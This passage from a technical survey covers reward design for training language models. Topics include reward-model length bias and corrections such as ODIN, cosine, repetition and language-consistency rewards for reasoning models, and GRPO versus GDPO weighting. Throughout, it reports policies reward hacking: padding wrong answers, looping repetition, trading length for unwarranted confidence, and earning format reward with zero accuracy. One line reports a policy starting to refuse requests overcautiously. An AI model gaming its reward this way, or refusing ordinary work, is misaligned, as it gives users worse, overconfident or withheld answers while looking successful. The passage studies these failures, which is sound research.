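Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop responses from growing longer. Their length penalty added (1 − length / N) · σ to the reward, where N was the longest response they wanted and σ was a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation. They also tried tripling the strength of the KL penalty, leaving overlong responses out of the training updates, and changing the preference data. The percentages below are win rates against ordinary PPO, so a figure under 50 means the policy did worse than ordinary PPO.

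| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Overlong responses left out | 127 tokens, 48% | training failed | training failed |
| Data balanced by length | not reported | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |

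"Training failed" means that the reward did not rise. With the length penalty, the reward rose in one of three settings, and the resulting policy was worse. Omitting overlong responses nearly halved response length on WebGPT without a significant loss, but failed elsewhere.

The reward model caused the problem. On WebGPT, people chose the longer response in only 56 percent of pairs, yet the model's reward had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how reward models learn. The model could not rank most pairs with any confidence, and its confident rankings, including the wrong ones, mostly placed the longer response first.

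Balancing the data meant dropping pairs until, at every difference in length, the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer. On Stack this produced the best result in the table, with responses that were shorter than the starting model's and preferred to those from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT it removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, a more recent paper by Kim, Oh and Lee, proposes generating additional pairs of responses that separate content from verbosity, instead of dropping pairs.

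### How ODIN takes length out of the reward

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model ends in one linear layer, called a head, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. ODIN has two heads, which give a quality score q and a length score l. It works as follows:

1. The sum q + l has to predict human preferences. If people preferred response a to response b, the loss is −log σ(q(a) + l(a) − q(b) − l(b)).
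2. A second loss, |ρ(q, L)| − ρ(l, L), separates the scores. L is the number of tokens and ρ is the correlation across a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when q has no correlation with length and l follows it perfectly.
3. A third loss pushes the weights of the two heads towards right angles, so that they draw on different features. Both extra losses would also be low if the quality head's weights shrank to zero, so the designers fix the size of the weights.
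4. Once the reward model is fitted, the designers discard the length head and train the policy on q alone.

The length head lets the model account separately for the part of the preferences that length explains. On held-out data, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

Chen and colleagues compared ODIN with a plain penalty of α per token, trying values of α from 0.000001 to 0.001. They used GPT-4 as the judge. Because GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, a single score per method would have been misleading, so they trained many policies with each method and compared the best scores at each average length. At the same average length, policies trained with the penalty scored higher than those trained with the uncorrected reward, and ODIN's scored higher still, both with PPO and with a simpler training algorithm.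 Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred ODIN's, most clearly at the longest setting of 260 tokens. The team had asked the students to consider brevity as well as clarity, relevance and the user's intent.

### Offsetting a bias or removing it

A length penalty leaves the biased reward in place and subtracts points for length to offset the bias. A fixed penalty per token cancels the bias exactly only if the reward model adds the same undeserved amount for every token. Suppose the reward model adds 2 undeserved points as a response grows from 100 to 200 tokens, and none after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token removes only 1 of those points, so padding a response to 200 tokens still raises its total reward. A penalty of 0.02 removes both, but it also takes another 4 points from a 400-token answer for its last 200 tokens, which earned no undeserved reward. Chen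 and colleagues add that the relation between reward and length shifts during training as the responses change, so a penalty that offset the bias at the start may not do so later.

The penalty is much easier to use than ODIN, which requires preference data and a newly trained reward model. A designer can adjust the penalty by changing one number between runs. However, applying the penalty at a different stage doesn't fix its shortcomings. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a test in which the penalty adjusted the scores used to label new preference pairs. Length fell only a little, and performance dropped.

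ODIN may also remove less of the bias than the correlation suggests. People preferred the longer response in 66 percent of ODIN's test pairs. The published accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer response higher in about 78 percent of pairs, and ODIN in about 73 percent. The correlation can still be near zero because it is calculated across responses to different prompts, whereas the policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

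*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), a correction that needs no retraining, has the same problem. It estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it from the score. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested it on five reward models with AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts. Across all responses, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the correction left the four newer models favouring shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. When the team used the corrected scores to pick the best of many answers to maths questions, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

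### Answers that ought to be long

A uniform length penalty subtracts the same amount per token for every prompt. At 0.01 points per token, a 400-token explanation has to be 2 points better than a 200-token one to earn the same reward. That may be reasonable when the user wants a single fact, but when the user asks for a thorough explanation, the longer answer earns less reward even if it is 1.5 points better. Lowering the penalty to allow such answers would also penalize padding less on every other prompt. ODIN has a similar limitation, because it discards the length score for every prompt.

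In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy ODIN loses on WebGPT. On pairs they call length-sensitive, ODIN ranked 45 percent wrongly, compared with 19 percent for an ordinary reward model. On the remaining pairs, ODIN ranked 39 percent wrongly, compared with 64 percent for the ordinary model. Overall, ODIN was 57.9 percent accurate and the ordinary model 62.2 percent. This loss is much larger than the one Chen and colleagues found on their own data.

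Their alternative keeps the length head and adds a third head, which takes only the prompt as input and sets the weight given to length. The reward becomes q + p(x) · l, and overall accuracy rises to 63.2 percent. After policy training, GPT-4o preferred the new policy's responses in 37 percent of comparisons and those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 28 percent. A bias toward longer responses can't explain this result, since the new policy's responses were shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. ODIN's policy won 28 percent of its comparisons and lost 31 percent.

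The error rates for the two kinds of pair are weaker evidence, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative length of the preferred and rejected responses and did not check what each prompt called for. Sorting this way almost guarantees that a reward model that favours long responses will do well on pairs where the preferred response is longer and badly on pairs where it is shorter.

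### Newer reward models and other biases

By 2026, some developers had overcorrected for length bias, and their reward models favoured short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one older reward model and four strong recent ones on school maths questions. Each question came with a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer about as long as the short one. The older model gave higher scores to wordy answers. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, tended to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding a standard length penalty to such a model makes this error worse.

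Two other known biases persisted. Prefacing a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement with the user above the correct answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases, even on questions they otherwise ranked correctly.

Fein and colleagues also found two biases that earlier work had not described in reward models. Scores depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options, and on how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation with style was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

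One correction works inside the reward model, without retraining it. For length, the method averages the model's internal state h over long answers and over short ones, and takes the unit vector p that points from one average to the other. It then replaces h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the component of h along p, and computes the score as usual.

The corrections by Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and expressed uncertainty, and reduced the bias for position in three of the five models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark was 70.1 percent before correction and between 69.3 and 70.1 percent after, depending on the correction. Removing the direction for agreement with the user did not work, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues consider style similarly hard to correct, because it is entangled with content. When they tested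 the length correction by picking the best of 64 responses, it improved the results for four of the five models. They did not train a policy on the corrected reward.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters and GPT-4 both favoured longer responses, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which the humans did not, so developers who replace human raters with GPT-4 add its own biases to their data. A designer could penalise each feature, but lists and bold text are sometimes useful, and each penalty would raise the same difficulty as a length penalty.

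### Whether the exploitation moved elsewhere

Most of this work did not test whether a policy that can no longer gain reward from length exploits something else. Singhal and colleagues measured length, reward and simulated preference. Chen and colleagues also checked that general benchmark scores held up, but left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. Lamparth and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *One Bias After Another*, reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training. They found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to another bias, and none for which anyone had measured how confident the trained policy sounded.

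They ran the missing test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained with GRPO against one of the newer reward models. They set the penalty at 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and did four runs at each setting. After training, the model answered open trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | Trivia accuracy | Average stated confidence | Multiple-choice accuracy |
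|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 192 | 56% | 81% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted the policy from writing longer answers to sounding more confident. Hedges add words and lower reward model scores, so a length penalty strengthens the incentive to drop them. The penalty clearly did harm, because training without it left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged. The explanation is less certain. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from wrong answers, which dropping hedges wouldn't by itself produce. The team did not test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident. The accuracy estimate at the highest penalty is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 29 to 52 percent.

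Responses in the experiment also grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty, so there was little padding to prevent. The highest penalty pushed them 22 tokens below the untrained model's average. The results therefore show what an unnecessary penalty can do, but are weaker evidence about one that removes real padding. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study that provides only limited evidence on that case, in which Miao and colleagues retested the length penalty from *A Long Way to Go* on larger models. Quality still declined late in training, and the policy had begun to refuse requests too cautiously, but the study did not compare its refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

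A simple model shows why such effects are hard to predict from the reward alone. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured on a standard scale, and only quality matters. Suppose also that these features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's responses, and that training uses a KL penalty of strength β. Removing length from the reward then changes average quality by −c / β, where c is the covariance between length and quality in the starting model's responses. Quality therefore rises if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, and falls if they tend to be better. The same formula gives the change in confidence if c is replaced by the covariance between length and confidence.

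The outcome therefore depends on both the policy and the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, the same corrected reward, with identical test results, improves the policy from one starting model and degrades the policy from another. They recommend using the corrected reward to train or to select responses, starting from at least two different models, and measuring confidence and flattery in the results as well as length and correctness.

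## Repetition, format and language terms in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Longer reasoning often helps them solve hard problems, so some designers reward length in certain cases instead of only penalising it. In one project, such a reward led a model to repeat itself, and the researchers had to add a second guard term to counter the repetition.

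### A guard that needed a guard

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models had already learned from examples to write long chains of thought. These chains kept growing until many ran past the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Responses that were cut off before the answer earned nothing, and training accuracy at times fell almost to zero.

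To control this growth, the researchers introduced a cosine reward, which depends on length as well as correctness. Short correct answers score higher than long ones. For wrong answers the order is reversed, which should encourage the model to think longer when it is likely to be wrong. For a response of t tokens and a limit of T, the reward is

r_L + ½ · (r_0 − r_L) · (1 + cos(π · t / T))

where r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L the reward just below the limit. The original paper prints r_0 and r_L in the wrong order, but *AAPO* (2025), which reuses the reward in a later training method, has them the right way round. In the main runs, r_0 and r_L were 2 and 1 for correct answers, and −10 and 0 for wrong ones. Any response that reached the limit scored −10.

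| Response length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 tokens (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

The cosine reward stabilised length and accuracy, and the model did better on several benchmarks. With more training, however, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers had treated as a sign that it was trying another approach.

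The values in the table show why repetition increased the reward. Suppose that padding a response from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens does not affect whether the answer is correct. The padding then lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.7 points and raises the reward for a wrong one by 7.1, so it raises the expected reward on any question that the model answers correctly less than 91 percent of the time. The average gain is 3.2 points if the model is right half the time, and 6.3 points if it is right a tenth of the time.

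### The repetition penalty, step by step

The second guard looks for repeated n-grams, which are sequences of N consecutive tokens. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty record of n-grams and a penalty of zero for every token.
2. Move through the response one token at a time and read the n-gram that starts at each token.
3. If the record already contains that n-gram, set the penalty for all N of its tokens to P.
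4. Add the n-gram to the record and continue.

With N = 3, P = −0.05 and each word counted as a token, consider the text "check the sum check the sum check the sum". The first three n-grams, "check the sum", "the sum check" and "sum check the", are new. The fourth repeats "check the sum", so words four to six each receive −0.05. The remaining n-grams are also repeats and extend the penalty to words seven to nine. The total is −0.30, and the first copy of the phrase receives no penalty. Overlapping repeats don't penalise a word twice, because step 3 sets the penalty instead of adding to it.

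Yeo and colleagues used an N of 40, which allows far more repetition. The model can write a three-token phrase 14 times without a penalty. The next token completes the first repeated n-gram, and the penalty falls on 40 tokens at once, for a total of −2. A formula that recurs in a proof therefore incurs no penalty. A loop of 1,000 tokens loses about 50 points, much more than the 10 points that a wrong answer can gain from length.

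The penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than when applied once to the whole response. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model learned more easily when the feedback showed where the repetition occurred. Penalizing the whole response also discourages any sound reasoning that came before the loop. In *DeLoop*, penalties on individual actions likewise reduced agents' looping much more than one reward per episode did.

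For the same reason, Yeo and colleagues discounted the penalty separately, giving each reward its own discount factor, and compared several combinations. Their training method, PPO, credits each token with the rewards that come after it, and a reward k tokens later counts for γ^k of its value, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the full penalty for a loop at the end of a response also applies to the opening sentence. If γ is 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens later counts for 37 percent and one 500 tokens later for less than 1 percent, so the penalty applies mostly to the tokens that lead into the loop. But the same discount on the correctness reward would remove nearly all the credit for a useful step 500 tokens before the answer.

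| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The results clearly favour leaving the correctness reward undiscounted. When it was discounted by a factor of 0.99, the model abandoned each approach too quickly and finished with lower scores than it started with on all four tests. The evidence for discounting the penalty is weaker. A penalty discount factor of 0.999 gave the best result on three tests, but a factor of 0.99 was no better on average than no discount, though the team used it in many of its other runs.

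The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model with the cosine reward twice, once with the penalty and once without it. With the penalty, the model did better on the benchmarks and its reasoning was shorter. They also found that when training accuracy was low, the cosine reward increased length more strongly, the model repeated itself more, and the penalty had to be stronger. This fits the arithmetic above, in which padding raises the reward more on questions the model usually gets wrong. A fixed penalty weight may therefore be too weak for hard problems, or early in training when accuracy is low.

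A designer could instead give every wrong answer the same score. This would remove the incentive to pad, but also the encouragement to think longer about hard problems, which was one purpose of the cosine reward. None of the settings that Yeo and colleagues compared combined a uniform score for wrong answers with a preference for short correct ones.

### Keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a guard added to make the model's reasoning easier to read. The developers first trained R1-Zero with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format. It solved problems well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For R1, they added a language-consistency reward directly to the other rewards. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If a correct answer earns 1, a chain of thought with half its words in another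 language loses 0.5, half as much as a wrong answer loses.

The team tested the effect of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that also tended to mix languages. Language consistency remained stable during training with the reward but steadily worsened without it. Maths scores were about the same in both runs, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The team accepted this loss because people prefer readable reasoning, which the accuracy reward doesn't measure. The test model was much smaller than R1, so the effect on R1 may differ.

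The conflict with accuracy can be sharper when a model has to work in a language it handles less well. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to respond in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the language reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), a model translating between Tibetan and Chinese was rewarded mainly for closeness in meaning, and without a language reward it often mixed the two languages. Users in both projects want output in a particular language, so the language reward partly describes the task and is not purely a guard.

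### A small weight for repetition and an override for format

Microsoft used a variant of the cosine reward to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus on maths problems with GRPO. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), a correct answer scores 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens, then falls to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. The score for a wrong answer rises from −1.0 at length zero to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens and then stays there. Format failures override these scores even if the answer is correct. An output that never ends scores −0.5, and one with a missing or malformed thinking block scores −1.0.

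A separate repetition score covers five-word sequences that occur more than five times. The developers calculate two figures: the share of all five-word sequences that these make up, and the count of the most frequent one divided by a fifth of the number of words. The repetition score is the larger figure with a minus sign. The final reward is

8/13 · (accuracy score) + 1/13 · (repetition score)

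Suppose a correct answer has 28,672 tokens, or 20,000 words, and repeats one five-word phrase 400 times in a row. Its length is halfway between 25,600 and 31,744, so its accuracy score is 0.5 + 0.25 · (1 + cos(π/2)) = 0.75. Dividing 400 by a fifth of 20,000 gives 0.1, so its repetition score is −0.1. The final reward is (8 × 0.75 − 0.1) / 13 = 0.454, compared with 0.462 for a correct answer of the same length without the repetition.

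| Output | Accuracy score | Repetition score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 20,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Correct, 28,672 tokens, with the loop above | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.50 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Never ends, one five-word phrase throughout | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.38 |
| Correct, malformed thinking block | −1.00 | 0 | −0.62 |

Because of the override, a correct answer with a malformed thinking block scores no higher than the shortest possible wrong answer. The repetition term can lower the reward by at most 1/13, or about 0.08, so it matters little when the outputs in a group differ in correctness. But it is the only term that distinguishes an endless loop from an ordinary wrong answer of 5,000 tokens. If every output in a group is wrong and at least 3,702 tokens long, GRPO's rescaling cancels the effect of the term's small weight, and the repetition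 score can determine which outputs training reinforces.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 74.6 to 81.3 percent after 90 training steps. Wrong answers lengthened faster than correct ones, which the developers attribute to the higher reward for longer wrong answers. But that reward stops rising at 3,702 tokens, so it cannot explain growth beyond that length.

*Time-R1* (2025), which trains a model to reason about time, calculates a length penalty and a repetition penalty and subtracts only the larger from the reward. This avoids penalising an output twice when it is long because it loops. The drawback is that reducing the smaller penalty doesn't raise the reward until the larger one has fallen to the same level.

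### A recipe from 2026 that uses vetoes

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use vetoes instead of weights for repetition and language errors. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to answer questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, which divides the criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is

m_content · m_format · (weighted sum of the criterion scores)

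where each m is either 0 or 1. The content factor is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The format factor is 0 if the response contains a repetition loop or mixes languages. A response over the length limit also scores 0.

Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria weighted 0.4 each and an additional one weighted 0.2. A response that meets only the essential criteria scores 0.8. If it switches to another language partway through, it scores 0. The designer has no repetition or language weight to tune, and quality elsewhere in the response cannot make up for a violation.

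However, looping can't lower the score of a response that already fails an essential criterion. If every response in a group fails, they all score 0, with or without loops, so training doesn't discourage the loops. This happens on hard questions, which are also where the model of Yeo and colleagues repeated itself. That model received a higher reward for longer wrong answers, whereas this reward gives no credit for length, so the policy is less likely to start looping.

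The model averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks with the full reward than with a standard verifiable reward, depending on the training data. Yu and colleagues changed the whole reward between these runs, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the vetoes.

### What a recipe can prove

Published recipes show which terms a team used and how it weighted them, but the model might have done as well without some of them. A change in the model's output during training isn't enough evidence that a term was necessary either. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) reports that a length penalty cut a medical model's average output from about 1,428 tokens to 245, before the average rose again to 465. But the same training also rewarded accuracy, format and the quality of the reasoning, and any of these could have affected length.

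An ablation, in which researchers repeat the training without one term, is better evidence. Guo and colleagues ablated each guard in their visual reasoning model. Removing the length penalty made responses 43.8 percent longer, in addition to the loss of accuracy described above. However, an ablation measures a term's value only in combination with the other terms in the reward. For instance, Yeo and colleagues' repetition penalty might have mattered much less without the cosine reward.

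Two ablations support format rewards. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) trained instruction-tuned models on maths problems in several languages. Without the format reward, average accuracy fell from 75.9 to 71.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.7 to 61.6 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. *DeepDive* (2025) trained an agent to search the web and tested it on 266 difficult questions. Accuracy stayed near 8 percent without a strict format reward and was about 2 points higher with it. That is a difference of only about five questions, but it persisted throughout training. In the same paper, a penalty for redundant searches reduced tool use by about 14 percent and raised accuracy by about a fifth late in training.

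### When format terms do harm

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, found the opposite with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Their usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They compared this with a stricter version that gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a final answer inside a LaTeX box.

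With the strict version, responses from Llama-3.1-8B quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the penalty discouraging many correct solutions, because base models often ignore the format at first. Suppose the model samples four responses: one correct and one wrong, both without a box, and two wrong ones with a box. The correct response has an advantage of +1.73 under the usual reward but −1 under the strict one, which gives both boxed wrong answers +1.

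Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the beginning, but under the strict reward it also lost accuracy later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. This is harder to explain, because the penalty has almost no effect on a model that nearly always complies. With the usual reward, average accuracy over several maths benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 percent for Llama and from 40.3 to 55.2 percent for Qwen.

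The different starting points may explain much of the disagreement with the two favourable ablations. A model that already follows instructions can usually produce the required format, so a format term rarely punishes its correct answers. The strict reward's penalty was also large enough to rank correct answers below wrong ones.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) successfully trained a base model without a separate format term. Its prompt already led the model to produce well-formed responses most of the time, and the reward program read the answer from between two tags. An answer outside the tags received no reward, the same as a wrong one, so the model quickly learned the format. In preliminary experiments, the team found that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking.

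A format reward can also reach its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Verma identifies this as the most frequently reported problem in the community discussions he reviewed. It happens when the task is too hard for the model to produce any correct answers. The outputs' rewards then differ only in the format score, so training reinforces well-formed wrong answers. Once every output has the right format, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. Because the total reward has risen, a developer who watches only that number may think the model is learning the task.

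Some of the early improvement in accuracy may come from better formatting. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a maths model trained on a format reward alone. For about 15 steps it improved as much as a model rewarded for correct answers, but then made almost no further progress, even after 100 steps.

Verma's remedy for well-formed wrong answers is a conditioned reward, like the search agent's, but a model that never answers correctly still has nothing to learn from. A separate reward for an easier step can help. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to turn written problems into programs, with some reward for any code that ran. Accuracy rose from 34.1 percent before reinforcement learning to 41.7 percent when only correct answers were rewarded. It reached 48.5 percent when the reward for running code had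 a weight of 0.5, although the model tended to write simple programs that ran without solving the problem. A smaller weight gave the best result. The model has to write code that runs before it can get the right answer, so this reward was partial credit for the task as well as a format check.

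## Accuracy against a length limit: lower weights or conditioned rewards

If a length guard reduces accuracy too much, a designer can lower its weight or condition the length reward on correctness, so that only correct answers earn it. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the two remedies in *GDPO* (2026), using maths problems and a limit of 4,000 tokens. They tested both with GRPO and with their own variant, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), which combines rewards differently.

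### What a summed reward loses

When training uses several rewards, GRPO normally adds them up for each output and then compares the totals within the group. In a group of two outputs with two yes-or-no rewards, the totals are (0, 1) if the first output earns neither reward and the second earns one. The code on the project page, NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO*, divides each total's difference from the mean, −0.5 or 0.5, by the sample standard deviation, 0.7071, which gives advantages of (−0.7071, 0.7071). If the second output earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2). The differences and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Training therefore reinforces an output that meets both criteria no more strongly than one that meets a single criterion.

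GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results afterwards.

| Second output earns | Totals | Advantages, rewards added first | Advantages, rewards normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | (0, 1) | (−0.7071, 0.7071) | (−0.7071, 0.7071) |
| Both rewards | (0, 2) | (−0.7071, 0.7071) | (−1.4142, 1.4142) |

Any weights apply to the normalised scores. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

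*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising them maps different mixtures of rewards to the same advantages. Normalising first preserves more of the differences, but not all. Liu and colleagues give an example with three outputs, two of which earn only the first reward while the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. They expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages, but with equal weights, each output's two normalised scores are opposites and cancel out.

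Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already normalised rewards separately, for a different reason. In a plain sum, the reward that varies most has the most influence on the advantage. They trained a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. One such output scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the untrained model's in 36 percent of comparisons, against 69 percent with separate normalisation.

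A simpler fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) then give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools. One reward, between −3 and 3, scored the tool calls, and the other gave 1 for the required format and 0 otherwise. They averaged the results over five runs.

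| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0 percent to unstable training. A more specific possible explanation is the rewards' different ranges. Tool-calling scores can differ by 6 points and format scores by only 1. When all the outputs in a group have similar tool-calling scores, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference in format, which otherwise remains a weak signal.

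### Why lower weights barely loosened the limit

In the maths experiments, a response earned a length reward of 1 if it had at most 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise, plus 1 for a correct answer. The models trained for 500 steps on competition problems, with 16 responses per question, each capped at 8,000 tokens.

The length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward, because a model can stop early on any question, even one it can't solve. With both training methods, GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness later recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

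Liu and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter version with different weights on the length reward. The table gives results for AIME 2024. Before training, the model solved 55.4 percent of these problems and exceeded the limit in 85.6 percent of its responses.

| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
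| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. Accuracy rose more steadily with GRPO, by about a point with each cut. But all eight runs left the model less accurate on AIME than before training.

A weight sets how much one score counts relative to the other, but does not determine which one the model learns first. At a weight of 0.25, four more responses within the limit add as much to the weighted sum as one more correct answer. With GRPO at a weight of 1, the share of responses within the limit rose by 83.5 points and accuracy fell by 5.2 points. That trade raises the weighted sum at any weight above about 0.06. Even the lowest weight tested was four times that, so it would still have rewarded the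 trade. The calculation is rough because the test problems differed from the training problems and the test allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens.

With GRPO, the length weight also cancels out whenever every answer to a question is wrong. This can't explain the GDPO results, because GDPO applies the weight after normalising. The drawback of GDPO is that it magnifies the length penalty as long responses become rare. If half of 16 responses are correct and 15 are within the limit, the penalty for the one long response is, before weighting, about twice the penalty for a wrong answer. A long correct answer then ranks below a short wrong one unless the length weight is under 0.48.

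Other length penalties are sensitive to small changes in weight. In *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), raising the weight from 0.004 to 0.005 cut performance from 54.8 to 22.5. Penalties that grow with every token are especially risky. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes one that shortened a model's average response on MATH-500 from 5,553 tokens to 561, while accuracy dropped from 88.8 to 68.0 percent. Methods with a yes-or-no threshold did not collapse in the same experiments. A threshold does not reward the model for shortening a response already within the limit.

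### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The conditioned length reward is 1 if the response is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise. At a weight of 1, conditioning changes the reward only for incorrect responses within the limit.

| Response | Total with the ordinary reward | Total with the conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, over the limit | 1 | 1 |
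| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, over the limit | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary reward gives as much for giving up early on a problem as for solving it at length, but the conditioned reward gives nothing for giving up. Liu and colleagues repeated the weight sweep with the conditioned reward, again on AIME.

| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
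|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

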